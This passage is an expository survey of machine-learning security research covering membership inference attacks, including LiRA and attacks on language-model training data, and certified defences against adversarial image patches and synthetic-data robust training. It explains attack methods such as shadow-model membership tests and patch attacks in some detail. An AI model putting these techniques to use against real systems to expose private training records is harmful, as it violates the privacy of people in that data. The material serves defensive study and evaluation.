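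### Re-testing the privacy defences

Other researchers had by then proposed defences against membership inference, and the designers of two prominent ones reported that they reduced attacks to roughly random guessing. Song and Mittal (2020) retested both in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*. They argued that privacy defences should also be tested against adaptive attacks, citing Carlini and Wagner's defeat of the ten detection methods among other work.

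Adversarial regularisation, which Shokri had helped to design, trains the classifier alongside a second network that attempts membership inference, and penalises the classifier when the second network succeeds. MemGuard leaves the classifier unchanged and adds noise to its output probabilities, chosen so that an attacker's network can't distinguish training examples from other data and the predicted label stays the same.

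The designers had tested both defences with attacks that were themselves neural networks, which can do badly if poorly tuned. Song and Mittal used simple thresholds instead, with a separate one for each class because a model may be more confident about some classes than others. One of their measures was new. Entropy, a standard measure of how uncertain a prediction is, ignores the true label, so a confident wrong answer scores the same as a confident right one. Their modified entropy corrects this:

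M = −(1 − p_y) · log p_y − Σ pᵢ · log(1 − pᵢ)

Here p_y is the probability the model gives to the true label, and the sum runs over all the other labels. A low modified entropy suggests that the example was in the training set. With two labels, a prediction that gives 90% to one of them has an entropy of 0.33 whichever label is correct, but its modified entropy is 0.02 if that label is correct and 4.1 if it is wrong.

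| Defence | Data | Attack accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy in the re-test | Best attack with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial regularisation | Shopping records | 51.6% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Adversarial regularisation | Hospital records | 51.0% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| MemGuard | Location check-ins | 50.1% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| MemGuard | Hospital records | 50.3% | 74.2% | 79.4% |

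Both defences helped somewhat, but adversarial regularisation lowered the classifiers' accuracy by four to six percentage points. Song and Mittal got about the same privacy and accuracy just by stopping ordinary training early.

MemGuard has a simpler weakness, because noise that preserves the classifier's labels cannot hide a gap in accuracy between training data and new data. On the hospital records, the classifier was almost perfect on its training data but right only about 52% of the time on new data. The best attack was to guess "member" whenever the classifier's label was right. The designers had tested MemGuard against six attacks. Four were not adapted to the defence, and the other two allowed for noise but not for how MemGuard chooses it.

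Song and Mittal also objected to judging privacy by an average over all records. They defined a privacy risk score, the probability that a particular record is a member given the model's output on it. If members and non-members are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

risk = P(M | member) / ( P(M | member) + P(M | non-member) )

and shadow models supply the two probabilities, class by class. On shopping records, the scores were typically within 0.05 to 0.09 of the true share of members, compared with about 0.25 for the output of a neural-network attack.

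Adversarial regularisation lowered the typical shopper's risk but raised it for a few, an increase that appeared in the scores but not in the averages. With the defence in place, an attacker could identify 0.2% of the members with 83% of guesses correct, while no member of the undefended model had a score above 0.8. Google added the group's evaluation methods to TensorFlow Privacy, its library for privacy testing.

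### Success at low false-positive rates

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), a team mostly at Google, soon took the criticism of averages further and applied it to Song and Mittal's own attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, they compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. The other has a 50.05% chance of being right about each user. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first violates anyone's privacy. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend fixing a low false-positive rate, such as one in a thousand non-members wrongly flagged, and reporting the share of members the attack finds at that rate.

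By this measure, thresholds on loss or confidence do poorly. An easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the network trained on it, so a low loss is weak evidence of membership. Carlini and colleagues' alternative, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, judges each record against its own history:

1. Train many shadow models, 256 in most of the tests, with the record in the training data of half of them.
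2. For each model, take the probability p it gives the record's true label and compute log( p / (1 − p) ), which spreads the values into roughly a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to those that did not.
4. Compute the same quantity for the target model, and divide its likelihood under the first curve by its likelihood under the second. A high ratio indicates a member.

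On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues measured a modest difference in average accuracy between Song and Mittal's attack (59.5%) and LiRA (63.8%). The difference was much larger at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, where Song and Mittal's attack found 0.1% of the members, no better than chance, and LiRA found 8.4%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the attacks found 1.4% and 27.6% at the same false-positive rate.

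Song and Mittal recognised that risk varies from record to record, but their method estimates it from class-wide statistics. Two images of the same class with the same modified entropy get the same score, even if one is so unusual that the network could only have memorised it. The method's high-confidence guesses also included more false alarms than it might seem. On the undefended hospital model, the strictest threshold found 21% of members, and 85% of the records it flagged were members, so it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of non-members.

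The 2019 results on hardened models are also based on average accuracy. They are good evidence that adversarial training increases the leak overall, but an advantage of 50% does not show that an attacker could identify any particular person with confidence.

Averaging an attack's success over the whole data set can hide the worst cases, even at a low false-positive rate. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found about 4% of members overall but the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The images most at risk were mislabelled or odd, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land.

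Aerni and colleagues then attacked five more defences, adapting LiRA to each and planting records chosen to be as exposed as the worst real ones. They found that the defences leaked about ten times more than standard tests had indicated. One of the five, SELENA, came from Mittal's group. It trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to copy, for each record, the outputs of only those models that had not been trained on it.

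At similar accuracy, all five leaked more than a well-tuned version of DP-SGD, a training method that limits how much any one record can move the weights and adds random noise. With enough noise, DP-SGD provably limits every membership attack, but the model becomes much less accurate. Aerni and colleagues got their result with too little noise for a useful provable guarantee.

### Membership inference on language models

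LiRA is still the usual benchmark. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes it as widely regarded as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates, and reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. This fits Song and colleagues' 2019 explanation that a model leaks when it does much better on its training data than on new data.

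Large language models tend to have a small gap of this kind. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, these models train on more data and see each text fewer times, so any single text leaves a fainter trace. Some recent attacks therefore combine evidence from many texts to test whether a whole data set was used for training.

Running LiRA on a language model takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to train many other models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance. For models that saw each text once, with the amount of text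 matched to the model's size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. Larger models were not consistently more vulnerable to the attack. Repetition had a larger effect, with one model's AUC rising from 0.57 to 0.80 over ten passes through the same data.

A text could be identified as training data and still be hard to recover. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, 713 were. Hayes and colleagues then gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each text and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to recover, an attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of producing the next 50 tokens.

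Models can also leak data from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and often private data set. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, using test records planted in the fine-tuning data. Records generated at a high temperature, which makes a model's text more random, were the easiest to detect, while those generated at a moderate temperature were the easiest to reconstruct.

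## Proved defences against adversarial patches, 2020 to 2025

Adversarial training made classifiers harder to fool but gave no guarantee, so a better attack could still lower their measured robustness. In 2020 the group, with Chong Xiang as first author, began publishing defences with proofs of robustness against one kind of attack, the adversarial patch.

A patch attacker picks a small region anywhere in the image, even on top of the main object, and can set the pixels in that region, and only those, to any values. Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017 with printable patches that made a classifier output a label the attacker chose. Patches suit physical attacks because anyone can stick one on an object, whereas changing every pixel of a real scene by a tiny amount is hard.

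The first defences were designed to find the patch and remove it, or to smooth suspicious areas of the image. In 2020 Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues defeated two of these with adaptive attacks, and proposed the first patch defence with a proof of robustness. Its training took so much computation that it worked only for small networks and low-resolution images.

### Why a small patch defeats an ordinary network

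In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) first examined how patches fool ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. With a patch on 3% of the pixels, the network mislabelled 99.9% of 5,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ImageNette, an easier subset with ten classes, it mislabelled 99.1%.

A network of this type computes a grid of features, each describing part of the image. A feature's receptive field is the set of pixels that can influence it. Each feature contributes a score for every label, and the network averages these scores to choose a label. In ResNet-50 the receptive fields are 483 pixels wide and the images usually only 224, so even a small patch falls within the receptive field of most features. On ImageNette, the patch raised the share of features that favoured a wrong label from 15.3% to 56.4%.

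The averaging makes the problem worse, because a few extreme scores can outweigh many ordinary ones. Suppose 90 of 100 features favour "dog" over "cat" by 5 points each, a total lead of 450. An attacker who controls the other ten can overturn that lead by making each favour "cat" by 46 points. Xiang and colleagues found that patches did produce unusually large scores for the wrong label.

### PatchGuard: small receptive fields and robust masking

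PatchGuard limits how many features a patch can reach, then limits what those features can do. For the first step, Xiang and colleagues mostly used BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 with smaller filters, in which each feature depends on a square only 17 pixels wide. Along each axis, a patch can affect at most

w = ⌈ (p + r − 1) / s ⌉

features, where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the receptive field and s the distance between neighbouring receptive fields. The brackets mean rounding up. A 32-pixel patch covers 2% of a 224-pixel image. With r = 17 and s = 8, w is 6, so the patch can affect at most 36 of BagNet's 676 features.

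The second step, robust masking, treats each label separately. It sets negative scores to zero, finds the w-by-w window of features with the highest total score for that label, removes the window and adds up the remaining scores. The defence outputs the label with the highest remaining total.

To see why this works, take a wrong label and let t be its total score outside the attacker's window. The attacker adds a score e inside the window, and the defence removes a window with score e′. What remains is

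t + e − e′ ≤ t

because the defence removes the highest-scoring window, so e′ is at least as large as e. However strong the patch, the wrong label's total can't rise above t.

The attacker can at most reduce the right label's scores in their window to zero. The defence then removes a second window of scores, which are genuine evidence. If the right label's remaining total still exceeds every wrong label's t for every possible position of the patch, no patch of that size can change the answer for this image. The share of test images that pass this check is the certified robust accuracy. Xiang and others later adapted this approach to language models that read retrieved text, isolating the attacker's influence and combining the parts securely.

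| Data and patch size | Undefended ResNet, clean images | PatchGuard, clean images | PatchGuard, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 2% | 99.6% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 76.1% | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 97.0% | 84.6% | 57.7% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from a different network, which classifies narrow strips of the image. On ImageNet, the best earlier defence had certified 14.0% of images, with a clean accuracy of 44.4%.

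PatchGuard was fast, at 16.6 milliseconds per image compared with 11.8 for ResNet-50, but it lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by more than 21 percentage points. Nearly all of that loss came from the small receptive fields, since BagNet-17 reached only 56.5% even without any defence. Larger fields would recover some accuracy but let the patch affect more features. On ImageNette, widening them from 17 to 33 pixels raised clean accuracy from 95.0% to 96.3% and lowered certified accuracy from 86.7% to 86.0%.

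### PatchCleanser: masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) avoided this trade-off by masking the image itself. If a blank square hides the whole patch, any classifier, including the most accurate ones with large receptive fields, can label the rest of the image.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is. Trying masks in many positions will produce at least one image free of the patch, but the defender can't tell which one. Minority Reports, a 2020 defence by David Wagner and others, treated disagreement between the model's predictions on the masked images as a sign of attack. It could raise an alarm but not recover the right label, so an attacker could keep the system from giving any answer.

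PatchCleanser first needs a covering mask set, meaning that for every possible position of the patch, at least one mask hides all of it. Masks the same size as a 32-pixel patch would need 193 positions along each axis of a 224-pixel image, or 37,249 in total. Larger masks can be further apart. For an image of width n, a patch of width p and k mask positions per axis, the spacing s and mask width m are

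s = ⌈ (n − p + 1) / k ⌉    m = p + s − 1

With six positions per axis, the stride is s = ⌈193 / 6⌉ = 33 pixels and the mask width is m = 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, and the last one ends at the edge of the image. A patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 63 and fits under the first mask, while one that starts a pixel later fits under the second. Combining the positions on both axes gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

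The algorithm can return a label in three ways:

1. Apply each mask on its own and record the 36 labels. If they all agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, go through the masks whose label differs from the most common one. Keep each in place and add every mask in the set, in turn, as a second mask. If the 36 resulting labels all agree, return that label.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the most common label from the first round.

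A clean image usually needs only the first round of masking. On an attacked image, most masks typically leave the patch visible, and the model predicts the attacker's label. When a mask hides the patch, the model predicts the right label, and that prediction stays the same in the second round.

The proof requires two-mask correctness, which means that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks in the set, including two copies of the same mask. Suppose an image meets this condition and an attacker adds a patch. Let C be a mask that hides the patch completely. The attacked image masked with C is identical to the clean image masked with C, so the classifier labels it correctly, with or without a second mask.

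- In the first round, C gives the right label, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one.
- In the second round, suppose a first mask has given a wrong label. When the algorithm adds C as the second mask, the classifier gives the right label. The 36 labels therefore can't all agree on the wrong one, and the algorithm rejects that first mask.
- If the most common label in the first round is wrong, C is one of the masks that disagree with it. Every second mask added to C gives the right label, so the algorithm returns the right label in the second round and never falls back on the most common one.

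This argument does not depend on the attacker's method or knowledge. The certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on accuracy under any adaptive attack, so Xiang and colleagues did not need to run such attacks. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an image that fails it may still be safe.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reduced a Vision Transformer's accuracy on clean images from 84.8% to 83.9%, and its certified accuracy was 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the pixels. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on clean images, which is lower than the accuracy PatchCleanser guaranteed under attack.

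Some of this gain came from using a better classifier. With a ResNet, PatchCleanser certified 53.0%, still twice PatchGuard's figure, but this ResNet was more accurate than the one in the PatchGuard study. Xiang and colleagues also fine-tuned their classifiers on images with two random squares blanked out, a technique called Cutout, to make them less sensitive to masks.

### The limits of a certificate

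The 62.1% figure applies to one square patch no larger than the defender assumed. A larger patch may not fit under any mask, and then the proof no longer holds. The defender can plan for larger patches, but this requires larger masks, which hide more of the image from the classifier. Certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image. Clean accuracy stayed above 80% at both sizes.

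A patch's shape matters as well as its area, because a long thin strip can extend beyond a square mask. Xiang and colleagues found six mask shapes that together cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the pixels. On 500 ImageNet images, the guarantee against all these rectangles held for 49.8%, compared with 68.2% for square patches alone. Two separate patches of 1% each were also harder to defend against than one of 2%. With two patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks, and certified accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for the single patch.

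The proof does not cover attacks that slightly change the whole image, or poisoned training data. It would also have helped little against the custom signs that the group drove past in 2018, because their patterns spread across the sign. A mask large enough to hide the pattern would have hidden most of the sign too.

Certification also requires the true label, which a deployed system doesn't have. Xiang and colleagues used certification only to estimate how often the defence would hold, and wrote that they did not aim to guarantee the result for any individual image after deployment.

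*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking whether every pair of masks gives the same label as the unmasked image can't certify a successfully attacked image. If the clean image would have passed this check, a mask over the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label of the unmasked, attacked image. PatchCleanser may still return the right answer, but the user has no certificate for it.

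MRCert uses up to four masks at once to allow for an image that already contains one patch and might receive another. Its certificate means that no further patch could change the returned label. Because a further patch could restore the original pixels, the label must also be the one the clean image would get. On ImageNet, with a 16-pixel patch, MRCert could certify 35.1% of attacked images in this way. The certificate assumes that the input contains at most one patch, and the certified label can still be wrong if the classifier would have mislabelled the clean image.

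### The cost in computing, and PatchCURE

PatchCleanser has to run the classifier at least 36 times per image, and many more times if its predictions on the masked images differ. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, this took 672 milliseconds per image on one graphics processor, compared with 44 for PatchGuard. With fewer, larger masks, they cut the time to 79 milliseconds and kept clean accuracy at 82.7%, but certified accuracy fell to 44.3%.

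Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) reported in *PATCHCURE* that the strongest patch defences require 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. They attributed this to where the masking happens. PatchGuard runs the network once and masks the final features, which takes little computation but requires small receptive fields throughout. PatchCleanser masks the input, so it must rerun the whole network for every mask.

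PatchCURE splits the network into two parts and uses PatchCleanser's two-round algorithm to mask blocks of features, instead of pixels, between them. The first part has small receptive fields, so the patch can corrupt only a limited block of its features, whose size follows from the same formula as in PatchGuard. This part runs once, and only the second part, which has large receptive fields, has to run again for each mask.

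The designer can choose where to split the network. A late split leaves little of the network to repeat, while an early split lets more of it use the whole image, which usually improves accuracy. Splitting before the first layer gives PatchCleanser.

For the fastest versions, Xiang and colleagues built a Vision Transformer with small receptive fields and reduced the second part to little more than adding up features and choosing a label. These versions ran about as fast as an undefended Vision Transformer, and their certified accuracy on ImageNet was more than 18 percentage points higher than that of earlier fast defences. PatchCURE made the trade-off between robustness and speed adjustable and much less severe, but its fastest versions were still less robust than PatchCleanser, and closing the gap required more computing.

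### Images with several labels

All these defences assume that each image has one correct label. A street scene may contain a dog, a bicycle and several people, and a multi-label classifier should report all of them. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025), in *PatchDEMUX*, extended certified defences to this task by treating it as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each kind of object, and protecting each answer separately with a single-label defence. When that defence is PatchCleanser, the extra labels add little computation, because one run of the classifier on a masked image produces all the answers.

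The certificate bounds how many objects an attacker can hide or falsely add. Jacob and colleagues used these bounds to calculate a guaranteed precision (the share of reported objects that are present) and a guaranteed recall (the share of present objects that the classifier reports).

Certifying each label on its own is too pessimistic when there is only one patch. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide the dog and the bicycle, and a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels passes its own check, so the guaranteed recall would be zero. But the patch can't be in both places, and at least one of the three labels must survive. PatchDEMUX therefore records the positions at which each label is vulnerable, and counts how many labels are at risk at each position:

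most objects hidden = max over positions r of [ number of labels vulnerable at r ]

In this example the maximum is two, so the guaranteed recall is one third. The same counting method works for objects that a patch could falsely add.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on about 41,000 images from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They measured average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On clean images, the defence lowered it from 91.1% to 85.3%. Under attack, the defence guaranteed 41.8% when they certified each label separately and 44.9% when they took the patch's possible positions into account. On PASCAL VOC, which has 20 kinds of object, the defended classifier scored 92.6% on clean images and was guaranteed 56.0% under attack. The guarantees are much lower than the clean scores partly because many objects in these scenes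 are small enough for a single mask to hide.

### Better training and the highest certified figures

According to Jacob and colleagues, PatchCleanser was still the best certified defence for single-label classification in 2025. Its guarantee depends on a classifier that can label masked images correctly, so one way to improve the defence is to change how that classifier is trained. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the random squares used in Cutout training with the masks that the classifier handles worst.

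The 36 masks form 666 distinct combinations of one or two, too many to try on every training image. Their method, Greedy Cutout, finds the single mask that raises the loss most, keeps it in place, and then finds the worst second mask. This takes 71 runs of the classifier per image. Training with it raised PatchCleanser's certified accuracy against a 3% patch from 58.1% to 62.3% for a Vision Transformer on ImageNet.

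Training matters even more for images in which a small detail determines the label. Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to the German traffic signs that the Princeton group had used in 2018 (*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, 2026). With a ResNet-50 trained on unmasked images, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the pixels.

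Tests on a smaller network showed why. Masks at the edge of the image caused error rates of about 3%, but the four central masks caused error rates of 50% to 59% because they hid the number or symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. That network had no certified speed-limit signs.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, but accuracy on unattacked signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Their baseline was weak because it lacked the Cutout training that PatchCleanser normally includes. They also used only 2,000 test images and trained each network once. Even so, the large gain suggests that certified accuracy on ImageNet is a poor predictor of certified accuracy on a task with different images.

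In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a much higher certified accuracy on ImageNet, 75.5% against a 2% patch, with 84.5% clean accuracy. CertMask needs only one round of masking. Its masks overlap so that at least k of them hide any possible patch (k = 6 in the main tests). If the predicted labels for the masked images disagree, CertMask returns a label that occurs exactly k times, or the most common label if no label does.

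The paper proves that enough masks cover every patch, but not that this rule then chooses the right label. An attacker might influence the labels from masks that miss the patch, giving the right label one extra vote and a wrong label exactly k. The rule could then return the wrong label. PatchCleanser's second round is meant to prevent this kind of manipulation.

CertMask's figure is also close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports reached in Xiang and colleagues' tests on the easier task of detecting a patch, so it is not directly comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%. Lyu and colleagues also quote 64.9% certified accuracy against a 2% patch, with 82.4% clean accuracy, for a version of Greedy Cutout that keeps PatchCleanser's full proof.

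## Synthetic images as training data for robust models, from 2021

Better training raised the certified accuracy of patch defences without any new images. But the shortage of images was a problem for defences against attacks that alter every pixel slightly. Adversarial training has to fit a whole region around each training image, and the group's 2019 privacy study had shown that the resulting robustness carries over poorly to new images.

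Extra training images improve robustness. In 2019 Yair Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 photographs to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and reached a robust accuracy of 59.5%, compared with about 53% for networks of similar size trained without them.

Collecting photographs that match an existing data set is expensive. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) asked whether a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data, could supply them instead. The model would learn from the 50,000 photographs already in the data set, so it would have no new information about cats or lorries. Any benefit would have to come from how well it filled the gaps between those photographs.

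They also used a generator to test how much additional data could help, training networks on between 2,000 and 10 million generated images, with and without adversarial training. With few training images, adversarial training considerably lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The drop shrank as the number of images grew, and on an easier task with only cars and lorries it almost vanished.

### When robustness carries over to real images

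Sehwag and colleagues call the source of the generated images a proxy distribution, meaning an approximation of the distribution that real images come from. Their theory concerns the average distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example:

Rob(h, D) = average over (x, y) from D of [ min over x′ with h(x′) ≠ y of d(x, x′) ]

Here h is the classifier, D the distribution of real images x with labels y, and d a measure of distance. Suppose h has trained on a finite set S of images from a proxy distribution D̃. Its robustness on real images is then at least

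Rob(h, S) − | Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, S) | − | Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, D̃) |

The first term is robustness on the training images. The second is the penalty for moving to new synthetic images, which more training images can reduce. The third is the penalty for moving from synthetic to real images, which may remain however many images the generator produces.

To limit that last penalty, Sehwag and colleagues use the conditional Wasserstein distance. Take all the real dogs and all the synthetic dogs, and pair them so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Do the same for every class, then average over the classes:

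cwd(D, D̃) = average over classes y of [ min over pairings of the average of d(x, x̃) ]

where x is a real image of class y and x̃ its synthetic partner. If each class is equally common in both distributions, then for every classifier h

| Rob(h, D) − Rob(h, D̃) | ≤ cwd(D, D̃)

The proof relies mainly on the triangle inequality. For a real dog image x and its synthetic partner x̃, the nearest image to x̃ that h does not label "dog" is also an adversarial example for x. Its distance from x is at most its distance from x̃ plus the distance between x and x̃. Averaging over all pairs gives one side of the bound, and swapping the roles of real and synthetic images gives the other. If an attacker needs an average change of 1.0 on synthetic images and the distributions are 0.2 apart, the average on real images must lie between 0.8 and 1.2.

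No better bound of this kind holds in general, because for any classifier some proxy distribution makes the two sides equal. But the bound covers the average distance to an adversarial example, whereas robust accuracy is the share of images that withstand attacks within a fixed budget. The distance between the real and proxy distributions is also hard to calculate for real photographs from samples alone. Sehwag and colleagues checked the bound on artificial data drawn from normal distributions. The theorem therefore gives a reason to look for a generator close to the real data, but no numerical guarantee for the networks they later trained.

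### Measuring closeness with a discriminator

To choose between generators, they needed a measure they could estimate from samples. One candidate is a discriminator, a network trained to tell real images from synthetic ones. An ordinary discriminator is of little use because it can identify synthetic images from good and bad generators alike. Even a four-layer network was at least 94.6% accurate on all seven generators in their tests.

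Their solution was to let an attacker alter the images. If the two distributions are close, small changes are enough to make real and synthetic images look alike, and the discriminator soon does no better than a coin flip. If they are far apart, it keeps working under larger changes. Their measure, ARC, adds up the discriminator's advantage over a coin flip across all budgets:

ARC(D, D̃) = ∫₀^∞ ( R(ε) − ½ ) dε

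where R(ε) is the best accuracy any discriminator can achieve when the attacker may change each image by up to ε. A low ARC suggests a good generator.

Sehwag and colleagues proved that the conditional Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC. When a real image and its synthetic partner are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the midpoint, where no discriminator can separate them. A high ARC therefore means that the distributions are far apart, but a low one doesn't mean that they are close. The support for using ARC to choose a generator comes from experiments.

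For that experiment, they drew a million images from each generator, adversarially trained a small network, ResNet-18, on those images alone, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. Six of the generators were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train a generator to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones. The seventh, DDPM, was a diffusion model, which is trained to remove noise from images and generates new ones from pure noise. The table compares ARC with FID, a standard measure of image quality based on differences between the features another network extracts from real and synthetic images. Lower scores are better on both measures.

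| Generator | ARC | FID | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 0.06 | 3.17 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 0.32 | 2.92 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 1.09 | 12.96 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 1.19 | 11.26 | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 1.30 | 4.30 | 33.7% |
| NDA | 1.43 | 12.61 | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | 1.55 | 4.61 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generators correctly, while FID ranked StyleGAN first and two of the worst generators third and fourth. Training on the 50,000 real photographs gave 48.7%, so a million images from the diffusion model did better than the photographs it was trained on.

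Very small changes made DDPM's images almost impossible to tell from real ones. GANs often produce realistic images that lack variety, which may be why their images were easier to tell from real ones. Only one of the seven models was a diffusion model, so the experiment can't show whether diffusion models in general are better.

### PORT: training on real and synthetic images together

The training method, PORT (proxy distributions in robust training), minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

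min over θ of γ · ( average of L_adv on real images ) + (1 − γ) · ( average of L_adv on synthetic images )

L_adv is the loss under attack, as in ordinary adversarial training, and θ denotes the network's weights. The group chose γ = 0.4 after trying a range of values. Each training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic images, so training takes about twice as long regardless of how many images the generator supplies.

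DDPM produces images without labels, so a separate classifier labeled the ones for CIFAR-10. The classifier had been trained on the same 50,000 photographs and was 99.0% accurate on the test set.

Sehwag and colleagues then used a robust discriminator to select images. An image's synthetic score is the lowest probability of being synthetic that the discriminator gives it under any change of up to a quarter of a brightness level. A low score means the image can easily pass for real. They sorted six million images into ten groups by score, and the best group gave up to four percentage points more robust accuracy than the worst. In practice, keeping the best 10 million of 15 million images raised robust accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.7 points over 10 million random ones.

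The table shows the results under L∞ attacks. CelebA contains celebrity faces, which the network sorted into four classes by sex and by whether the person was smiling. AFHQ has 15,000 images of cats, dogs and wild animals. The ImageNet images were 64 pixels wide, and the attack budget for them was 2 brightness levels instead of 8.

| Data | Clean accuracy, baseline | Clean accuracy, PORT | Robust accuracy, baseline | Robust accuracy, PORT |
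|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 87.0% | 53.1% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.4% | 65.9% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| CelebA | 82.4% | 84.8% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| AFHQ | 98.4% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 86.5% |
| ImageNet | 54.8% | 55.1% | 28.1% | 28.4% |

Clean accuracy also rose in every case, although defences usually reduce it to gain robustness. The CIFAR-10 baseline is the same network trained without synthetic images. The best earlier network without extra data had reached 57.2% robust accuracy, and PORT beat it by 3.4 points with about a sixth as many weights. On CIFAR-100, PORT beat the strongest earlier method by 1.2 points at equal clean accuracy.

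The gain on ImageNet may have been tiny because the group generated relatively few synthetic images for it, only one for every three real ones, compared with 200 for every real one in CIFAR-10. Generating a million CIFAR-10 images took about a day on four graphics cards, and each ImageNet image took about ten times longer. The choice of generator also mattered. With StyleGAN's images in place of DDPM's, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.5%, slightly worse than with no synthetic images.

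PORT also improved certified robustness. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label, which makes it possible to prove that small L2 changes to the image won't alter that label. For an L2 limit that includes every L∞ change of up to 2 brightness levels, synthetic images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.6% to 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for Carmon's 500,000 real photographs.

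### RobustBench and its fixed set of attacks

Sehwag and colleagues measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. AutoAttack is also the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that opened the same year to make defences comparable, since many papers had reported defences as more robust than they were. Sehwag was a joint first author of the leaderboard's paper, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), and Mittal was a co-author.

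AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy loss.
2. The same attack with a loss based on differences between logits. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect this loss, so the very large logits that made defensive distillation look strong would not stall it.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
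4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that uses random search and no gradients.

None of them needs tuning by hand. The result is an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might break more images.

RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation for each input, because standard attacks tend to fail on them for reasons other than robustness. Its fixed set of attacks, AutoAttack, can still miss weaknesses in the models it accepts. For one such model, AutoAttack lowered the designers' reported robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%. When Croce and colleagues then restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, the figure fell to 7.4%.

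In that case the black-box attack had beaten the gradient attacks by a wide margin, which Athalye and colleagues had listed in 2018 as a symptom of obfuscated gradients. AutoAttack now gives a warning when this happens. RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders and publishes the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

A fixed set can't replace those attacks, because a defence's designer knows in advance what it contains and can adjust the defence until it scores well. A fixed set can also fail on an unusual design. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) describes a defence that compares an image's features with typical features for each class. Those typical features depend partly on another classifier's predictions, so a slight change to the image can flip a prediction and shift the comparison abruptly, which makes gradients a poor guide for an attack. Wang warns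 that a standard test would give a false sense of security, and also attacks substitute models with usable gradients. However, Wang designed both the defence and its adaptive test, so an outside attack would be more convincing.

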